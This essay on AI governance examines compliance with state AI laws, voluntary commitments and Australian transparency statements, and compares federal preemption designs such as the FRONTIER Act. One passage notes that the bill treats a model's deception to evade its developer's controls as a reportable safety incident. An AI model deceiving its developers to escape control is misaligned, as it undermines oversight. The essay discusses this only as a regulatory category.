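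Withdrawal is attractive when a law bans the product itself, because the company has no compliant version to sell. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The developer of Ash, a therapy app, responded by blocking people in Illinois from setting up profiles. It told them in a message that the state was still working out its policy on such services (Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025)). It also urged them to email their legislators, as Shastri reported in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda* (2025). Leaving Illinois gives up only one of 50 state markets, and an app can return quickly if the law changes.

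Earkick, a competing app, stayed in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that much of the law was "very muddy". In September 2025, Earkick's website stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and began calling it a "chatbot for self care".

That change may have reduced Earkick's legal risk. According to Quartz (2026), the Illinois law does not apply to apps sold only as self-help. But CNN describes the law as covering any AI service intended to "improve mental health", which could still include the panda. The state's regulator told CNN that it reviews complaints case by case, so a company that attracts no complaints may reasonably expect no investigation. The two developers had similar products and faced the same ban, and their different responses probably depended largely on how each judged the legal risk.

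### New York City's hiring-tool law

Examples like these don't show how common each response is. New York City's Local Law 144 offers broader evidence because researchers and auditors have tried to measure compliance with it. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use certain AI tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test each tool every year for differences by sex and race. They must also publish the results and notify candidates. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

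*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early test in which 155 Cornell University students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and asked employers to correct any mistakes. They confirmed that 18 employers (5%) had published audits and 13 (3%) had published notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

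This does not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used AI to hire, and others may have sent notices by email or put their audits where the students did not look. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so an employer that gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor is covered, while another employer using the same tool may decide it isn't. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer was required to have one.

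Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law. A deployer like this one can drop a tool and stay in the city more easily than a developer whose whole business is the tool.

The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were that low, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below 0.8. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to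 publish it.

Federal law gives employers a reason not to publish their audit results. The city law does not require a ratio of 0.8, but an employer that publishes a lower one gives rejected applicants evidence for a federal discrimination claim. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year, and losing a discrimination case could cost much more. A lawyer might therefore advise an employer to break the city law to avoid a federal lawsuit. In 2025 President Trump weakened this reason somewhat by telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

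The Cornell figures describe the law's first five months. A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025 and examined the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings:

- The city department responsible had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems.
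- The auditors made test calls to the city's complaint line about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the department.

These failures matter because the city relied on complaints to find violations. The audit does not give a citywide compliance rate, but it shows that the department could easily have missed violations, so a low number of penalties is poor evidence that employers were complying. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints, so employers may face a higher risk now.

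### Companies' promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House, including to test models before release and protect their weights. There was no penalty for breaking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies had met each one in what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on about 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

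On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later.

Protecting model weights had the lowest score. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but 17% fits its other figures better. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, three met two, and the remaining two must have met one each. The total is eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

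The 17% score may understate what companies did. They had promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how, and a detailed account could help someone steal them. The study gives a company that kept its precautions secret the same zero as one that did nothing. The watermarking scores may overstate what companies did. The average was 92%, but half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and scored well partly because the commitment did not apply to them.

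Wang and colleagues also can't say whether the promises changed anything, because they did not score the companies' practices from before the signing or compare signatories with similar companies that had not signed. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly without White House involvement. The study is more useful as evidence of how much an outsider could verify 12 to 18 months after most of the companies had signed.

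### Transparency statements in the Australian government

Since February 2025, Australia's federal AI policy has required most departments and non-corporate agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) points out that the policy sets no consequence for an agency that fails to comply.

The Australian National University's Australian Public Service (APS) AI Tracker follows these statements. Its software visits each agency's statement every day, saves a copy and records any changes (Swift 2025, *APS AI Tracker*). On 12 June 2026, its *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* listed 126 agencies, of which 112 had published a statement, three had not, and 11 were exempt. The software had recorded 436 changes since November 2025.

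If the exemptions are right, 97% of the agencies that should have published transparency statements had done so. But APS AI Tracker's *About this tracker* calls its classification a best-effort reading of each agency's obligations, and the compliance rate depends heavily on which bodies count as bound by the policy. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found statements for 101 of the 173 bodies it treated as eligible, or 58%, in November 2025. That month, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the policy, gave Weatherall and colleagues a list of 92 bound bodies, all of which it regarded as compliant.

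Neither list seems fully reliable. One agency on the DTA's list had stopped operating in 2014, and Weatherall and colleagues found no website or statement for it. They also identified 30 other bodies that might be bound but for which they found no statement. Some of these, such as the Reserve Bank, are corporate entities, which the policy only encourages to publish, so 30 is probably too high. In March 2026 the DTA (2026) published a central register and reported that all 94 bound agencies had complied and 20 more had published voluntarily. The Department of Veterans' Affairs, for example, had published a statement although the policy exempts the defence portfolio.

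A published statement may also be of little use to readers. The median statement in Pan and colleagues' sample was 498 words long and needed roughly college-level reading skills. Weatherall and colleagues read 110 statements and found that 19 only repeated or paraphrased the official standard on how AI affects the public. Treasury, for example, ruled out any use of AI that people might deal with directly, or that might significantly affect them, "without human intervention". A reader can't tell whether people never deal with its AI or deal with it under human supervision.

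The APS AI Tracker helps outsiders notice when an agency quietly changes its account. Its page *Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water* shows that in April 2026 the department replaced a promise to finalise its guidelines on AI risk with a statement that it had finalised them. Readers still can't tell from this whether staff follow the guidelines.

New York's experience suggests that governments can also leave important AI systems out of their own reports. In the state's first inventory, only 13 of about 100 state agencies reported using AI that could directly affect the public, and New York Focus found that the inventory omitted several high-profile AI programmes. In New York City, a state audit raised concerns that the city relied on agencies to report their own AI systems and that risk assessments were sometimes voluntary (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room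 for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026)).

### Whether binding force changes conduct

| Duty | Consequence of a breach | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a bias audit (Local Law 144) | Fine of up to $1,500 a day | 18 of 391 employers had a visible audit in late 2023 | How many employers had to publish one |
| Keep eight promises to the White House | None | Companies met 53% of indicators on average by the end of 2024 | Unpublished work, and what companies would have done anyway |
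| Publish an AI transparency statement (Australia) | None stated | 112 of 115 non-exempt agencies had published by June 2026 | Whether the statements are accurate or useful |

The only duty here that carries a fine has the lowest compliance figure. The three figures measure different things, so they don't show that fines discourage compliance. The White House signatories chose to make their promises, while the city imposed its law on employers. A bias audit costs money and may expose an employer to lawsuits, but an Australian agency can write its statement in an afternoon, and the DTA keeps a list of which agencies have sent one.

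The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a penalty has little effect when the regulator rarely looks for violations and the company decides for itself whether the law applies. Employers may then follow a binding law less than they would follow a public promise that journalists and researchers can easily check. Australia's high publication rate also suggests that persistent reminders from a central agency can secure compliance with an easy, visible requirement without any fine.

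Binding law changes some companies' conduct. Ash left Illinois because of a statute, and one employer stopped using AI to hire in New York City because of the city's law. None of the three bodies of evidence shows how typical these cases are. A better test would compare the same employers' hiring in New York City and nearby New Jersey before and after the city's law took effect. Researchers would need employers' internal records, since public websites don't show which tools an employer uses.

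### How New York moved towards California

Lawmakers can spare companies some of these choices by copying one another. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 differed considerably from the bill California enacted that September. According to Brookings, it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while California's limit was $1 million. The New York act also barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

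Governor Hochul agreed to sign the act only with amendments that brought it much closer to California's text. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and removed the deployment ban. By January 2026, Kodama and Chen considered the two laws so similar that they did not discuss New York's separately in their guide. They noted only its shorter reporting deadline and more detailed safety frameworks.

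A developer can easily handle both remaining differences with one strict policy, by writing a framework detailed enough for New York and publishing the same document in California. It has no reason to build a separate model for either state, and little reason to leave two of the country's largest markets.

The benefit to the public is less certain. The laws' strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. New York's original $30 million maximum could have reached 6% for the smallest of these companies. The state also replaced a direct limit on releasing dangerous models with duties that mostly concern planning and disclosure. Supporters of the change can reasonably answer that two states enforcing the same modest law may achieve more than a single state with a stricter law that developers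 fight in court.

Convergence also weakens an argument for federal preemption. Brookings reports that OpenAI and Google did not oppose California's act but stressed the need for preemption to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The New York and California acts are now nearly identical, so they are much less of a patchwork than the original versions were. They may still diverge, because the two regulators can interpret the same words differently and either legislature can amend its act alone. Other states may also add costs, such as the independent auditor in the Illinois bill, which neither California nor New York had required.

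## Floors, ceilings and mutual recognition as ways to join the tiers

New York moved towards California by choice, and either legislature could move away again next year. A lasting fit between two tiers needs a rule about whose law gives way, or about whose work the other tier has to accept. Five designs cover most of the proposals:

- A *ceiling* stops the lower tier from demanding more than the upper tier does.
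- A *floor* lets the lower tier demand more, but not less.
- A *temporary bar* suspends lower-tier laws for a fixed period.
- Under *mutual recognition*, each government accepts the other's assessment or approval as it stands.
- With a *common evidence file*, a company prepares one set of documents and each government makes its own decision.

| Design | Who decides | If the upper tier's rule is only voluntary | What it costs |
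|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The upper-tier legislature, with courts judging which laws exceed the limit | A statute can still bar state laws, which leaves no binding rule | Stronger local protection |
| Floor | The lower tier, if its law is protective enough | There is no floor, and each state keeps whatever law it has | A single national rule |
| Temporary bar | The upper-tier legislature, until the bar expires | No binding rule applies until then | Years of state lawmaking |
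| Mutual recognition | Whichever government assesses first | There may be no official assessment to accept | Each government's own check |
| Common evidence file | Every government separately | The file is still useful if the company prepares one | A single answer |

A federal agency can't create a ceiling by publishing guidance, because guidance doesn't displace state law. Congress can create one, even if it sets no binding AI rules of its own. In May 2025 the House passed a bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, objects that the ban would have displaced a very broad category of state law without replacing it. Congress has deregulated this way before, but much more narrowly. In 1978 it stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left in place their laws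 on damaged luggage and airport zoning.

Mutual recognition works best when a product raises the same few concerns everywhere. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur merely because it was weaker than German law required. German buyers could read its strength on the label. Hiring software is harder to accept on trust, because it may work well on French applicants and badly on German ones. Companies would also have a reason to seek out the most lenient assessor.

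A common evidence file requires less of governments. Australian agencies could reuse a vendor's security tests even if they rated the same chatbot differently. The vendor saves paperwork but still has to wait for several decisions, any of which could be a refusal.

### The draft with a three-year bar

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would have exempted generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office.

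The draft offered binding federal duties in exchange. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors. Frontier developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California. But these duties did not replace every state rule that would have been lost. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that lists, among the laws the bar would displace, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The closest federal provision to that binding rule was a NIST pilot programme to design a template for documenting models.

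It was also unclear which laws the bar covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state laws don't neatly separate development from deployment. Suppose a state requires companion chatbots to respond safely to users who mention suicide. A company might comply by adding a filter to the finished product, which looks like deployment, or by retraining the model, which looks like development.

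Section 121 was the only part of the draft with an expiry date. Once it lapsed, states could have added to the federal duties, so the draft was in effect a ceiling that would turn into a floor. But Congress can extend a temporary bar. In 1998 it banned taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the draft's preemption (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The research group LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent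 first step.

### The FRONTIER Act's lasting ceiling

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill with four co-sponsors on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

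- disclosing how developers assess and manage catastrophic risks
- auditing or verification by outsiders
- reporting safety incidents to governments

This bar has no expiry date. Savings clauses, which list what a law leaves untouched, preserve state rules for deployers and users, state protections for children, state laws that don't target AI developers, and rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The White House's March recommendations to Congress would also have left states free to regulate their own use of AI, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

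The bill gives states more in return than the 2025 ban did. Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large ones would need an independent compliance audit every year. At least every six months, a federally licensed organisation would also have to assess whether the very largest developers' precautions were adequate. States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue over violations. A state's case would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same conduct.

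The word "new" in section 9(b) is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states impose after the act passes, in which case California's and New York's existing laws would survive, or it could mean obligations beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California and New York laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as the clause's targets, which fits the second reading better. But under that reading, a state law that repeated the federal duties might survive, and developers would still have to report twice.

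More seriously, the bill displaces state duties for more companies than it regulates. Its federal duties cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its bar on state law protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a developer trained a model with half that much computing power and then lost control of it, the federal reporting duty would not apply, and a state apparently could not impose one aimed at AI developers. This gap could grow, because the Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

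A court might narrow the bar because its subheadings refer to "frontier AI", but expressly limiting the bar to companies with federal duties would be safer. Bullock recommends matching the scope of preemption to the scope of federal policy in this way. Trahan's office describes section 9 as matched to the "governance functions the Act occupies", which is broadly true of the subjects it covers but not of the companies.

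LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that H.R. 9925 was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. If H.R. 9925 does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

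### Proposals in the Senate

Senators have proposed several other ways to join the tiers. Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' September draft would override state AI laws and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models. A draft released in March by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would preempt only the state laws that conflict with it.

A bill from Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and direct it to help federal agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that the bill would let agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so displace state laws by implication. That seems doubtful unless the agencies also issue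 binding rules, because best practices that a company can ignore don't regulate the field.

Cantwell has since proposed a framework for frontier AI. Londono (2026) gives it a mixed review in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and argues that a federal law will help consumers and industry only if it is a "unifying, preemptive statute". Cantwell supports a uniform federal standard, according to Jung. But supporters of a uniform standard can still disagree about whether states may add to it, and a framework displaces no state law until Congress enacts it.

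### Who judges whether a state law is more protective

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", meaning the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) connects the rewrite to Democrats taking control of the House in January, and asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The Center for American Progress (2025) had already argued for a strong federal floor that preserves state authority.

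Other federal laws differ on who decides whether a state's rules are more protective than the federal ones. The health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) preserve "more stringent" state provisions, and courts usually compare the two laws provision by provision when someone sues. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial privacy, a federal agency determines whether a state law gives consumers greater protection. The Clean Air Act lets California judge whether its vehicle emission standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. California still needs a federal waiver, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of Congress that cancelled three such waivers.

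The choice of method could change the penalties for developers covered by New York's reporting law. Suppose Congress enacted the July bill's reporting duty as a floor. Both the bill and New York's law set a 72-hour deadline. New York allows a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the bill allows up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. If a developer with an earlier violation reported one day late, New York's penalty could be three times the federal one. If it reported ten days late, the federal penalty could reach $10 million, while New York's could not exceed $3 million if the state treated the delay as one violation.

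New York's list of incidents is also narrower in places. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state frontier laws require actual harm where the June draft did not, and the July bill likewise counts any theft of model weights, even if no one is harmed. A judge comparing the laws as a whole would have to weigh New York's higher penalty for short delays against its narrower coverage. Comparing them provision by provision is much easier. The state's penalty could stand, and its narrower list would do no harm because developers would still have to report the other incidents under federal law.

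That method fails when two kinds of protection compete. The July bill has developers report incidents to the Commerce Department confidentially. If a state instead required them to publish every security flaw within 24 hours, customers could protect themselves sooner, but attackers would also learn about flaws that other developers had not yet fixed. Which law is more protective depends on whom it should protect and from what.

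A floor clause should therefore state its purpose, such as reducing the risk of catastrophic harm, and specify who applies the test. It also needs a default for the months or years before anyone rules. Jung reports that Anthropic wants any preemption construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favour of state authority. Under that default, a developer would keep following the state law until a court decided otherwise, which would be an unnecessary burden if the state is wrong. The opposite default would leave the public without the extra protection in the meantime.

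### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains a frontier model once and sells it in every state. If California required a test that delayed a release by two months, users in Ohio would probably wait too, although they have no vote in California. State rules on training and testing can become national rules in this way.

The costs can also multiply quickly. If 30 states each required their own audit, a developer would pay for 30 audits of the same model, and the last 20 would probably find little new. States could also impose contradictory duties. One might require a developer to publish a security flaw immediately, while another prohibited publication until the developer had fixed it. During a serious incident, the same engineers might have to contain the damage and answer dozens of regulators. Londono argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork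 of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

Bullock opposes broad preemption but accepts much of this. He thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development, and warns that early rules can lock a technology into a bad path.

The best reply is that states can harm one another by failing to regulate. If a developer in a state with no safety rules releases a model that helps someone attack a power grid, the blackout may happen in California. The national market is therefore a good argument for a binding federal rule, but not for a ceiling with only guidance beneath it.

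The cost argument also depends on duties that mostly don't exist yet. In November 2025, Bullock judged that the state AI laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers. California's frontier law took effect soon afterwards, but New York's closely resembles it. A shared report form, or an agreement to accept one audit, would remove much of the remaining duplication and still let states add duties. Neither would help if state duties contradicted each other, in which case Congress may need to choose one rule.

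### The case for state authority

No federal statute yet imposes safety duties specifically on frontier developers, so a state that gives up its own law now exchanges a binding rule for a promise. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objects that the June draft would have put the federal government in charge of most oversight, despite its record of failing to enact AI safeguards. States have also been faster. California enacted its frontier law in September 2025, ten months before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, and a June 2026 Associated Press story describes states returning with more targeted bills after governors rejected broader ones.

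The federal bills are good evidence that state experiments are useful. The June draft copied California's 15-day reporting limit, and seven weeks later the sponsors' July bill replaced it with the 72 hours that New York and Illinois had chosen. Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft, unlike the state laws, didn't count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident. The July bill counts it if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

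Bullock draws the same lesson from electricity. Cities were its main regulators at first, states began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress took charge of interstate transmission and wholesale sales while leaving retail sales to the states. Nobody could have divided the work sensibly in the 1880s, when power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers. But that settlement took half a century, and people who expect AI to become dangerous within a few years can fairly object that this is too slow.

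Defenders of a ceiling can also say that states aren't running real experiments, because if every state gets the same model, nobody can compare how safe it is with and without California's rules. States can test whether a deadline is workable or a definition is clear, but they can learn much less about whether the law prevents catastrophes. States also lack the federal government's classified intelligence, which matters for judging whether a model could help build a weapon.

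These are good reasons for the federal government to lead on catastrophic risks, but weaker reasons to stop states from regulating how a landlord or hospital uses a model, because the effects of those uses are mostly local and states can compare results.

### One incident under five designs

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model that its developer sells in two states. The strict state requires a report within 48 hours, and the other state has no rule. Federal guidance recommends a report within 10 days, with no penalty for ignoring it. The table gives the developer's binding duties under each design, first with this guidance and then with a binding 72-hour federal law in its place.

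| Design | With federal guidance only | With a binding 72-hour federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling set by statute | None | Report to the federal agency within 72 hours |
| Floor | Report to the strict state within 48 hours | Both the 48-hour state report and the 72-hour federal one |
| Three-year bar | None for three years, then 48 hours in the strict state | 72 hours, with the 48-hour duty returning after three years |
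| Mutual recognition | A report within 10 days, if the strict state accepts reports made under the guidance | 72 hours, if the strict state accepts the federal report |
| Common evidence file | Report to the strict state within 48 hours, in a form the other governments can use | Both duties, with one report that meets them |

If the federation has only guidance, a ceiling or a three-year bar is the worst choice, because the developer could lawfully tell nobody. A floor would change nothing. Mutual recognition would weaken the strict state's rule by eight days, and only that state's legislature could agree to it. The common file is the only design that might help the state with no rule, since its officials could, with permission, read a report that the developer had to write anyway. They would still have no power to demand one.

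With a binding federal law, the ceiling looks much better. The strict state loses 24 hours, while people in the other state gain the benefit of a duty their legislature never passed. Under the FRONTIER Act, that state's attorney general could also opt in to receive the report and sue if it came late. A legislator from the state with no rule could reasonably vote for this ceiling, even though a colleague from the strict state would oppose it.

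A floor combined with a common report would probably suit both states. The developer would write one report within 48 hours and send it to two governments, which costs very little more than sending it to one. New York already plans something similar by asking for a copy of the federal report. Congress has a stronger case for a ceiling on audit requirements and on rules about how developers train a model, if it first makes its own requirements in those areas binding. A second audit can cost as much as the first, and a stricter state's training rules could force developers to change a model for the whole country.
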